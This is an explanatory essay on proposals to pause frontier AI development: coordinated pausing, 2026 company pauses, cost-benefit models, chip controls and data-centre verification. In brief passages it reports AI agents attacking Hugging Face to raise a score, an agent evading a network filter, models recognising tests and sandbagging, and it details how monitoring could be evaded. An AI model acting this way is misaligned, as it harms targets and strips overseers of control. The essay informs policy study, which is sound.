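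The institute recommends two subjects for the AI dialogue between Washington and Beijing. The governments could draw up compatible guidelines for managing the risks of automated research, and begin to discuss which verification technologies they would accept and whether each side or a third party would do the checking. Neither step would commit them to a slowdown. Seven other recommendations are meant to extend or secure the American lead, partly through tighter controls on chips. The institute estimates that lead at about eight months and argues that a longer one would give the United States leverage in negotiations and time to be careful.

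### Coordinated pausing

An earlier scheme has a clearer trigger. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper from the research organisation GovAI, proposes five steps:

1. Developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the capability and put safety precautions in place.
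5. Each developer resumes only when it meets agreed safety thresholds.

Under this scheme, one company's failure stops related work at all of them, so the first developer to discover a danger doesn't fall behind by reporting it. The Institute for Progress would instead redirect only the company that crossed a threshold.

The July attack on Hugging Face shows a practical weakness in the scheme. Even if every company had joined, OpenAI could not have warned its rivals until a week later, when it traced the attack to its own agents. Some rivals might have been running similar experiments in the meantime.

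Companies also have a reason to test less, because a company that tests thoroughly will find dangerous capabilities more often and have to pause more often. When it reports a failed test, it tells its rivals that a new capability is within reach. A company far behind the frontier may resent having to stop because the leader's model failed a test that its own models could not have failed.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the wider problem. Suppose a joint slowdown is worth 3 to each of two companies and a race is worth 2. If only one slows down, it gets 1 and the company that races gets 4. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2. If monitoring exposed cheating so quickly that racing alone was worth only 2.5, each would do better to slow down as long as it expected the other to do the same. The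 best argument for building verification first is that it can make an agreement stable even if the companies become no more altruistic.

*Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of the scheme. In the first, companies pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. In the third, a single auditor tests all their models, which makes lenient testing harder. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pauses.

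The paper identifies antitrust law as a particular obstacle. American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because such agreements leave customers with less choice and higher prices, and a pause agreement could look like one. The legal risk is greatest in the second version and smallest in the fourth, where companies obey the government instead of making a deal with each other.

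A legal exemption would have to be worded carefully. The Institute for Progress examined a bill that would let AI companies share information about threats, and warned that the bill's protection works only as a defence in court. A company would probably not raise that defence until it had handed over many documents. The institute wants judges to dismiss such cases promptly. But the exemption it supports covers sharing information about threats, and an agreement to slow down would need a broader one.

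### What the companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted some of their own work in 2026. The August and September entries below come from the companies' posts and from agency reports at the time. The last entry comes from UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

| Company | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited until 28 August |
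| Anthropic, August | External cybersecurity tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the reinforcement learning |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, until January 2027 |

The companies made all these decisions themselves. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI's September pause followed the discovery that an agent in a training run had got around a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Brockman says in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* that OpenAI also stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive after the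 Hugging Face attack.

Anthropic says it delayed in November because it wanted better protection for the new model's weights and better alignment before it began, not because of an incident. It moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, started to move more than 100 others, and fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied in January.

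These episodes show that a leading company can stop its most valuable work for weeks, give the staff something useful to do, and survive commercially. But if Chinese developers are eight months behind, as the Institute for Progress estimates, a six-week delay uses up about a sixth of that lead. American rivals are much closer, and they kept going. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that the Press Trust of India describes. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI later said that its pause had come at a "real competitive cost", and it used this to argue for common standards.

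The episodes are therefore a limited test of a pause across rivals. No company stopped because another had, so they provide no evidence that companies would reciprocate. Repairing a security failure is also in a company's own interest, so it is easier to stop for that than for a danger that would fall mostly on other people. Nobody outside Anthropic could confirm the most recent delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knew the original date and only Anthropic will decide when the work is good enough to proceed. The company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors in October, before its shares went on sale. A false statement there would have carried legal risk, so the delay was probably real, but investors could not have checked its length.

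### Whether preparation replaces action

Critics suspect that companies talk about slowing down later so that they can keep speeding up now. Infobae wrote that in the first essay Anthropic committed only to letting others watch, while slowing down always depended on somebody else. The November delay partly answers this criticism, though six weeks is short. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators have not received the full access that companies promised. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. If Amodei would not, his objection to a pause isn't really about China, and better verification would not change his mind.

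Supporters reply that a slowdown without tools would be unenforceable or crude. The Institute for Progress expects that if serious harm comes before those tools exist, a frightened public may demand something like a ban on new data centres, which would also block harmless uses of AI. People can also support preparation and still ask for more. Mowshowitz strongly endorsed the employees' request, but wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that he would go somewhat further.

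The reply is convincing about the tools, which governments would need for almost any agreement, but weaker about the decision to use them. Pachocki thinks AI could speed up its own development as early as 2027, while the institute's consortium would still have to recruit experts, run contests and build several pilot sites. The employees' letter contains no threshold, and OpenAI and the Institute for Progress have both put off setting theirs. A company that wanted to show it was not stalling could publish the test result at which it would stop, and let an outside auditor run the test.

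## The case against a pause

Opponents of a pause have different and sometimes conflicting reasons. Some think superintelligence is too distant, or too much like earlier technologies, to justify drastic rules. Others expect it soon and want it to arrive quickly because it might save billions of lives. Some worry about which country will build it first, or about what governments would do with the power to stop it.

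### Too early, or the wrong kind of danger

Mowshowitz, who defends Plan A, writes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the strongest and loudest objection is that superintelligence isn't coming any time soon. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist, has long held a version of this view. In a May 2024 post on X, he compared planning to control superhuman AI with worrying in 1925 about the safety of transatlantic passenger jets. Nobody could have made those jets safe before the turbojet was invented, and once they existed, engineers made them safe through decades of small refinements.

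LeCun also doubts that an intelligent machine would want power. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that the drive to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, so machines need not have it.

The comparison with jets depends on engineers being able to see a failure and survive it. Kokotajlo doubts they can do so with AI that recognises when it is being tested. The Hugging Face attack partly supports each side. OpenAI investigated the failure and tightened its controls, as LeCun would expect, but only after missing it for about a week. The agents needed no evolved urge to dominate to carry out the attack, because they were trying to get a better score.

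Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that Plan A settles too much in advance and leaves little room for trial and error. The AI Futures Project replies in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that the plan is "extremely iterative". It argues that companies already experiment but choose what the market wants, and that slower progress would give governments time to respond to the evidence. This answers the objection well for models, which researchers could study for years, but less convincingly for the chip registry, the capability ceiling and the treaty itself, which would have to work almost the first time.

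Zuckerberg objects that companies can slow down on their own. ETV Bharat reported in September 2026 that he saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. Like Musk's idea of holding back finished models, such a delay leaves the company free to use the model internally and doesn't require its rivals to wait.

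In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They think the main dangers come from people who use AI for terrorism, cyberattacks or exploitation, and that the best protection is to make society resilient and prevent a monopoly on AI. They argue that measures against superintelligence would weaken this protection by concentrating control. If they are right, a pause could make these dangers worse as well as waste time. Plan A partly avoids this problem by helping more developers catch up, but the MIRI halt and a single international project do not.

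When AI will become dangerous is an empirical question, but forecasters define the event differently. The forecasting website Metaculus asks its users about a "general AI system" that must pass several tests. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

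| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, July 2026 | Superintelligence, if the American and Chinese governments do not act | 2030 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | AI that can, among other things, pass a long adversarial Turing test and assemble a model car | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, June 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
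| AI experts, June 2026 | The same | 2050 |

The last two dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100. The AI Futures Project date comes from its scenario. Different definitions explain some of the spread but not the largest gap, since the AI Futures Project expects superintelligence about 20 years before the survey's date for a lower standard. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Amodei has predicted even faster progress than the AI Futures Project. The mathematician Olle Häggström reports in *Full speed ahead!* that Amodei thought "a country of geniuses in a data center" might arrive as early as late 2026, though perhaps a few years later. In September, Anthropic still found no area of its own research that AI could handle with full autonomy.

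Alliancy, a French technology magazine, reported in September 2026 that LeCun still considers large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. A different kind of AI could still reach it, so his view gives more reason to doubt the early forecasts than to think the danger will never come.

Supporters of Plan A can accept much of this uncertainty. Scott Alexander points out in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that nobody expects governments to adopt the plan immediately, and that even in the scenario they act only in 2028 or 2029, when an intelligence explosion is visibly close. If progress stalls before then, they don't have to adopt the plan. People who want a halt now, such as Krueger, can't give this reply and have to argue that waiting for clearer evidence is too dangerous.

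### What a delay would cost

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) believes AI could kill everyone, but argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the risk may be worth taking. He compares superintelligence to heart surgery. A patient who refuses surgery can't die on the operating table, but will die of the disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill them, including ageing.

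Suppose people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for about 1,400 more years on average. A launch that killed everyone with probability *x* would then increase average life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 were greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33 per cent.

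That calculation compares launching now with never launching. The value of a pause depends on how much risk each year of waiting removes. If the starting risk is 10 per cent, people who launch immediately have a 90 per cent chance of the long life. In Bostrom's model, 2.5 per cent of people die during a year of waiting. If safety research reduces the risk to 5 per cent in that year, the chance of reaching the long life rises to 0.975 × 0.95, or 92.6 per cent. If the risk falls only to 9 per cent, the chance drops to 88.7 per cent, and people would have done better not to wait.

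But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population. The model's rate is more than three times as high because it spreads deaths evenly over time, although most people now alive will die decades from now. At the actual rate, waiting a year is worthwhile even if it only reduces the risk from 10 to 9 per cent, since the chance of survival is then 0.9925 × 0.91, or 90.3 per cent, compared with 90 per cent without the wait. The model therefore greatly overstates how many people would die during a short pause.

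For longer delays, suppose *p* is the starting risk and *r* is the continuous rate at which it falls. If *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence, the best delay is (1/*r*) × ln(*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)), or zero if that is negative. These are some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Remaining risk removed each year | 5% starting risk | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 80% starting risk |
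|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Much of the disagreement about how long a pause should last comes from different estimates of these two numbers. If Kokotajlo, who thinks loss of control more likely than not, put the risk of everyone dying at 50 per cent and expected research to remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the model would recommend 9.4 years, close to Plan A's decade. With a starting risk of 99 per cent and progress of only 1 per cent a year, which is closer to MIRI's outlook, it would recommend 35.5 years. Both numbers are empirical, but nobody yet knows how to measure them.

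The answer also depends on values. At a 50 per cent risk and 1 per cent progress, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately if people value all years of life equally. If they discount future years by 3 per cent a year, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If they also expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good, the best choice is again to launch immediately.

Bostrom favors moving quickly until AGI exists and then pausing, usually for months or a few years. He expects safety research to speed up at that point, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help them. Plan A also puts its longest pause late, at expert-level AI, but differs mainly in that it slows development beforehand and pauses for longer.

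Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. If governments pause too early and nothing bad happens, they may refuse to pause again when it matters. An exemption for national security could move AI development into the military. A temporary halt could become permanent, because the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer. The MIRI draft is vulnerable to this because its halt continues whenever the two leading members disagree. Bostrom suggests that at a dangerous moment in a close race, the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, while inspectors confirm that their biggest AI centres are idle.

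Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today. Whether future people should also count is a moral question that better forecasts will not settle. If they do, a year's delay barely harms them, while extinction prevents them from existing. Bostrom acknowledges that counting them can justify even very long delays. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not endorse counting only present people all things considered, but thought the view worth exploring as part of a more complete one.

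Häggström also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He guesses that most people would refuse to accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, though he offers no survey. His demand for consent is reasonable, but a pause also imposes a choice on people. The old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, and many of them would die during a pause.

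A pause would also cost investors money. *The Compute Coalition*, by the Carnegie Endowment researchers Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late costs about $543 million, more than 5 per cent of the centre's lifetime value. The biggest American technology companies planned to spend some $670 billion this year, mostly on such projects.

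However, the owners of those data centres could still sell access to existing models during a pause on training. Semafor argues that today's AI could drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped now. Most of that benefit would depend on building more data centres, so a ban on construction would do far more economic damage than a limit on training. Medical research could also continue with specialised systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A training pause would give up the additional progress from better general-purpose models, and nobody can say how many treatments would be lost as a result.

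### Keeping the democratic lead

The Carnegie researchers are mainly concerned with which countries host AI, because governments can tax, inspect and regulate data centres on their own territory. If authoritarian states took the lead, they could use AI to watch their citizens and gain a military advantage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also think such states are more likely to cause a disaster, because their officials hide bad news, as they did before Chernobyl. A clear democratic lead would reduce the pressure to neglect safety.

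The United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in 2025, and China had 14 per cent. China made only 1 to 4 per cent as many AI chips as the United States, but it generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity, and its government can override local opposition to new construction. A one-year delay would move the United States from second to fifth place in the researchers' ranking of ten countries as sites for data centres. The researchers therefore reject the moratorium on data centres proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which they say would give up the benefits of AI and let authoritarian competitors move ahead.

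This is a strong argument against a country stopping alone, but a much weaker one against a pause that China also observes, because freezing both sides would preserve most of the American lead in compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to build a larger share of AI, not for AI to accelerate everywhere, and a verified agreement could be compatible with that. Plan A would give away some of the lead in algorithms by publishing research, but the MIRI halt would not. President Trump's government prefers to stay ahead without such an agreement.

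A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to slow down. Bostrom finds a pause by the leader relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he says it is unclear who is ahead, and any lead is only a few months. Supporters of a longer pause think a few months is too little time to solve alignment. They also worry that a democratic government might abuse overwhelming power, as the American president did in one of the AI Futures Project's war games.

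Governments can test some of this disagreement by measuring how far Chinese developers are behind American ones, and whether they slow down when American companies do. Kokotajlo expects they mostly would slow down, but if Chinese researchers are making most of their advances themselves, an American pause would mainly help China catch up.

### Chip controls and civil liberties

Any enforced pause gives someone the power to inspect computers and shut them down. Bostrom warns that strong global enforcement could push the world towards totalitarianism, while weak enforcement would leave AI development to secret projects and uncooperative states. Several critics of Plan A called its chip rules a "global panopticon".

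Alexander replies in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the rules apply to chip factories, large buyers and data centres, which would have to register and allow inspections. Buyers would also need permission to resell chips. An H100 costs about $40,000, so people don't have one in their laptops. He estimates that regulation of the AI chip industry would go from about average to stricter than in 95 per cent of industries, while most people would notice nothing. Mowshowitz likewise argues in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that accepting real downsides to deal with a big problem isn't the same as authoritarianism.

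Alexander compares the rules to American controls on medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections, but few people call this a dystopia. The comparison supports inspecting chip factories, since even fewer companies make AI chips than medicines. It is less reassuring about privacy, because pharmacies also record each patient's purchases in a database that doctors across the state can search.

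Ordinary computers are not yet a serious problem for enforcing a pause. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model on phones and personal computers would take 5 to 10 per cent of all those in the world. No government could secretly recruit hundreds of millions of phones. The largest successful training run spread across different places reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips.

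But chips and algorithms improve. Alexander says that the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30 per cent a year. If that continued for ten years, and ordinary computers benefited equally, a laptop with the computing power of a $40,000 H100 would cost about $1,130. A school with 17 of these laptops could then exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents and be legally required to keep them in a monitored facility. A halt would probably slow chip development, and laptops are poorly suited to large training runs, but governments would still have to raise the limit or inspect ordinary buildings.

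Plan A can tolerate more consumer hardware because it sets no such limit on small clusters, but it depends heavily on slowing algorithmic progress. If efficiency kept tripling each year, after five years it would take 243 times fewer devices to match today's frontier. The share of the world's current phones and computers needed would fall from 5 to 10 per cent to about 0.02 to 0.04 per cent.

Alexander accepts that consumer devices may eventually need controls. If production of these devices were on course to double, which he expects around the mid-2030s without an AI-driven boom, governments might limit it with tradable permits or require chips that cannot train AI. People could still buy laptops without a licence, but they might pay more, and governments would decide what a personal computer could do. His claim that the rules spare consumers is convincing for the next several years, but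 less convincing if a pause lasts decades.

Plan A would also restrict freedom by banning new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, after 2030. Alexander considers this a real loss, but thinks companies may stop giving such models away anyway once they cost $10 billion to train. Public research is meant to compensate by letting many companies build similar models. The AI Futures Project predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would have at least a quarter of the leading laboratory's compute. Alexander is less confident, because a government could adopt the ban but ignore the duty to publish, or force foreign companies to block its citizens from using their models.

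He argues that much of the surveillance people fear already exists. In January 2026 the Trump administration introduced rules requiring chipmakers to verify their customers' identities, much as banks do. OpenAI already monitors ChatGPT conversations. Months before one user carried out a mass shooting in Canada, the company debated whether to report him to the police. Plan A would require consumer AI services not to retain users' data, which could improve privacy in this respect.

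That defence does not cover the MIRI halt, whose research ban could mean screening people's conversations with AI, so the civil liberties objection is much stronger there. Experiments could show how much of this monitoring is technically necessary, for example by testing whether inspectors can detect forbidden training without reading anyone's conversations. A future government might still monitor more than is necessary, and experiments cannot rule that out.

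## Whether declared data centres can be verified

A government that joins a pause has to let its rival check what its data centres are doing. The European Union, the United States and China already have rules or initiatives under which developers report on their own systems, but *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, argues that self-reporting doesn't replace outside verification.

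### What inspectors have to establish

Inspectors need to verify that the declared chips are present and do only permitted work. They must do this without learning the operator's commercial or military secrets, or few governments would let them in.

Counting the chips is the easiest part of verifying a declared data centre. Inspectors can compare the chips in the building with sales records, then watch the doors to make sure nobody removes any. Checking what the chips are used for is much harder, because a chip looks the same from outside whether it is running a model for customers or training a stronger one.

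Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led by researchers at the RAND Corporation, split this problem in two. Inspectors have to check that the work an operator declares really happened as described and followed the rules. They also have to check that this work accounts for everything the chips did, since an honest list of legal jobs is useless if it leaves out an illegal one. (Chips that nobody declared are a separate problem.)

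An operator could prove all of this by giving inspectors a copy of its data, but that would hand its model weights and customers' conversations to a rival. Plan A reduces this conflict by making research public. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo contrasts this with monthly visits by government auditors, between which a company could do what it liked. Plan A would put logs of the research online as it happened.

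A public log is the company's own account, so someone has to check that it is true and complete. Data centres that serve customers would stay private under Plan A, so inspectors would have to confirm that none of them was secretly training a model.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues reviewed the research, interviewed 18 experts and described six largely independent ways to check compliance. They think a full version of any one method could be enough to check compliance, but they recommend using several together.

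| Layer | What it observes | How ready it was in 2025 | What it has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Software and records of work inside the chip | Some versions are common, but not ones that rivals could trust | Nobody tampered with the chip's design or manufacture |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Engineers could add some to existing chips; the strongest need new hardware | The taps capture all the relevant traffic, and analysts can tell what work produced it |
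| Analogue sensors | Power use and other physical signs | The sensors and the analysis both need development | Power use shows how much computing took place, and the declared work is genuine |
| Whistleblowers | What employees know | Nearly ready | Enough people know of a violation, and one of them will report it |
| Interviews | Employees' answers and inconsistencies between them | Simple, with precedents | Guilty employees can't all lie convincingly |
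| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals and computer networks | Agencies already do this | Agencies can find the evidence, and other states will believe it |

Features inside the chip could give inspectors the most detailed view. Secure boot stops a chip from starting unless its software has an approved digital signature. Confidential Computing protects data while the chip is working on it and can produce a signed statement of which software is running. Together they could create a log that the operator couldn't alter.

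Verifying declared data centres is difficult because China and the United States would each have to trust the other's chips. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper for MIRI, Cankaya mentions researchers who sabotaged a chip without changing its circuit layout, so that even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the sabotage. He also writes that arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides in a nuclear inspection could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. He therefore advises the field to give very low priority to developing AI chips that both rivals can trust.

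Sensors avoid this problem because they stay outside the chip. Suppose power meters show that 10,000 H100s were busy for a 30-day month, but the declared jobs account for only 24 days. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed, the missing six days come to about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the MIRI draft's limit for a training run. Inspectors would notice such a gap, but a 1 per cent error in their estimate could hide about 10²³ FLOP a month, enough to reach the limit in ten months, or in one month at a site with 100,000 chips. An operator could also invent jobs to fill the gap, so inspectors would need to rerun some of the declared work.

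Whistleblowing requires no new technology. If 100 employees knew about a violation and each had an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 87 per cent. A government determined to cheat would involve fewer people, choose loyal ones and threaten them, so the real chance could be far lower. Interviews have the same weakness. Better lie detectors might help, but governments could easily abuse them.

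Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they concede that operators could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. An agreement signed soon would therefore depend mostly on employees and spies. A cheating state might also weaken several of the six layers at once, because the same government might control the staff, the building and the chip supplier.

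### One request through the MIRI design

Cankaya's design combines network taps with recomputation, which means rerunning part of the work to check whether the result matches. Engineers could add the system to existing data centres. Each side would trust only its own computers and simple optical parts that both could inspect.

A tap on the cable that connects a group of AI servers records the question going in and the answer coming out. Both are part of a stream of data that also includes other customers' requests and routine messages between machines.

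**Commitment.** The tap turns each batch of traffic into a hash, a short string calculated from the data. Anyone with the original data can calculate the same hash, but nobody can recover the data from it, and changing one character produces a different hash. The inspectors receive only the hashes. The operator keeps the data, or the means to reproduce it exactly, with a list of what it contains. Since the inspectors already have the hashes, the operator can't change the record later without the inspectors being able to detect it.

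*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a tap on every cable that carries information in or out of a cluster. Each tap would send out hashes of that information, and the operator would calculate the hashes too, to make sure that the tap isn't sending out anything else. Processors from the rival sides would check each other's hashes.

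Days or years later, the inspectors challenge the operator by picking some hashes at random. The operator must then provide the matching data, which goes into a sealed room inside the data centre so that the inspectors don't see it.

**Recomputation.** The room contains at least three small computer clusters built from different companies' parts. The operator trusts one, the inspectors another, and a third party another. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, then runs the declared model on the same question. If it produces the original answer, the operator's description was true. Software also checks whether the model was on the approved list and whether anyone used it for a forbidden purpose.

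The clusters compare their findings, and nothing leaves the room unless the findings match. If the checks find no problems, the inspectors might receive only a list of the hashes that passed. Otherwise, they learn which hashes belong to the suspicious data.

The recomputed answer has to match exactly. This is difficult because computers round their sums, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. AI chips do many such sums, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and the number of requests the model handles together. The operator has to record these details. Cankaya argues that only the number of requests changes while a model is running, so the extra record would be small. He has reproduced the calculations of one small model, Qwen3 4B, but his software is a proof of concept that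 he hasn't optimised for speed.

The design partly solves Kokotajlo's problem with monthly auditors, because a company can't freely use the time between visits if inspectors can check the records for any day since the last one. Inspectors could also recheck old work with better software, so a company that cheated would have to guess what future software might find. But late discovery is less useful in an intelligence explosion, when a month might be enough to change the balance of power.

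Training is harder to monitor than inference. A few hundred chips can handle inference without exchanging much data with the rest of the site, so inspectors can tap the connections around each group. In a large training run, chips constantly exchange data across the whole cluster, so inspectors would have to tap the connections around the entire cluster or the much faster ones inside it. For training spread across several sites, if developers insisted on it, one suggestion in the LessWrong discussion of *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute* is to treat each site as a separate unit and check randomly chosen fibre links that the operator couldn't predict.

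The design also depends on guards and physical inspections to monitor who enters, protect the taps and stop information from leaving by another route. Cankaya thinks hidden communication from the operator's servers can realistically be reduced to a very low rate, but not to zero. The sealed room needs stricter protection because the inspectors' computers work on secret data there. At 1,000 bits a second, a leak would take about 250 years to carry a trillion one-byte weights, but less than two minutes to carry a 10-kilobyte description of a training method. Leaking the method would matter less under Plan A, which would already have published it, than under an agreement that kept research secret.

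### What random checks can catch

Inspectors can recheck only a small part of the work, so they choose that part at random. If they divide the work into segments and recheck each one with a probability of 1 per cent, a single illegal segment has a 99 per cent chance of going unchecked. If a violation covers 500 segments, the chance that all of them go unchecked is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 per cent.

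This calculation assumes that the record is complete, that inspectors choose each segment independently, and that a recheck always recognises a violation. The result changes greatly if any of these assumptions fails:

| Situation | Chance that the 500-segment violation escapes |
|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 0.7% |
| A recheck recognises only half of the illegal segments | 8% |
| 400 of the illegal segments left no record | 37% |
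| Inspectors pick whole blocks of work, and one block contains all 500 | 99% |
| None of the illegal segments left a record | 100% |

More sampling can make up for imperfect rechecks, but not for missing records, because inspectors could examine every recorded segment and still miss work that the taps never captured. Baker and colleagues' sensors would help here, because unexplained power use could show that records were missing.

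Random checks usually miss small violations. At the same 1 per cent rate, ten illegal segments have a 90 per cent chance of going unnoticed. A large training run needs more than ten segments unless they are very long, but a request for help with a weapon needs only one. Random checks are therefore much better at enforcing a limit on training than at preventing every dangerous use of a model.

For a large site, the number of checks matters more than the share of work they cover. Cankaya imagines 200,000 chips that handle 17 billion requests a day. If inspectors check 3,000 of those requests at random, or about one in six million, and find nothing wrong, they can be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.1 per cent broke the rules. However, 0.1 per cent is still 17 million requests a day. If violations continued at that rate, each day's checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding one,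 so the violations probably wouldn't go undetected for long.

A failed check doesn't prove that the operator cheated, because a machine might have made an error. Cankaya expects inspectors to screen millions of jobs a day. If one honest job in a million failed by accident, screening three million a day would produce three false alarms daily. Treating each one as a violation would soon wreck the agreement, while dismissing them all would give cheats an excuse. Cankaya wants both sides to test the system for common faults and agree in advance how to investigate failures. He leaves the details open, which is a serious gap because governments would have to use the results to decide whether to punish a rival.

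### Which rules are easy to check

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project, because the project itself would give members the information they needed. They think states could also verify agreements to share knowledge or chips, if the sender accepted the risk of misuse.

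Rules about what data centres compute were not verifiable when Harack and colleagues wrote, but they expect that five years of serious effort could change this. A system for detecting and responding to AI emergencies might also become verifiable in that time. Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain difficult to verify, because the devices move around and armies don't want rivals to examine them.

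This seems to favour a single international project over Plan A, but members of a project like MAGIC would still have to verify other data centres to enforce its ban on large training runs elsewhere.

Harack and colleagues deliberately assume difficult conditions, in which developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, algorithms improve quickly, and the treaty covers secret military and intelligence uses of AI. Their methods should still work if conditions turn out to be easier. Exempting military data centres would make negotiations easier, but it would give each government somewhere to train a forbidden model.

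They propose installing simple monitoring devices in data centres and sending private computations to a separate data centre that both sides have verified. This requires more shared trust in hardware than Cankaya's design, in which each side checks the result on its own machines. The history of nuclear inspections supports Cankaya's caution. But his design works only if the three clusters don't share a weakness. Every monitored site would also need a secure room or a safe way to send data to one.

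The difficulty of verification also depends on what the treaty permits at a declared site. A complete shutdown is the easiest rule to check, because a large cluster can't run without power. A rule that allows inference but not training is harder to check, partly because much of reinforcement learning consists of a model answering questions, which is also inference.

The AI Futures Project has suggested slowing the connections between racks of chips. A limit of 10 megabytes a second would leave enough capacity for ordinary text. But sending a one-byte correction for each weight of a trillion-weight model would take about 28 hours, and normal training exchanges corrections after every step. Slowing the connections wouldn't reveal any secrets, but developers already have training methods that communicate much less, and nobody knows how well these would work at the frontier.

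Inspectors could also regularly wipe the machines' memory by filling it with random data and asking for parts of it back. This would destroy the unfinished results of a hidden training run. Cankaya estimates that each wipe would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their built-in drives. More frequent wipes would give a hidden run less time but interrupt legal work more often.

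Rules that allow some kinds of training but forbid others are even harder to verify, because inspectors have to understand the work. They could learn little from total FLOP about whether a developer had used a forbidden method. Software can easily compare a model with an approved list, but deciding whether a new method is dangerous requires judgement. Cankaya suggests using AI models as inspectors, though developers might learn to fool them.

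Test scores may also fail to show whether a model is under Plan A's capability ceiling. Inspectors could prove that a company gave a particular model a particular test and that the reported score was real, but they couldn't be sure the score showed everything the model could do. A model may perform below its true ability, which researchers call sandbagging, and Harack and colleagues list this among the open-ended challenges of model evaluation. Baker and colleagues argue more generally that even perfect verification shows only that a developer followed a rule, and that someone still has to show that following it makes AI safer.

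### What exists and what is still a design

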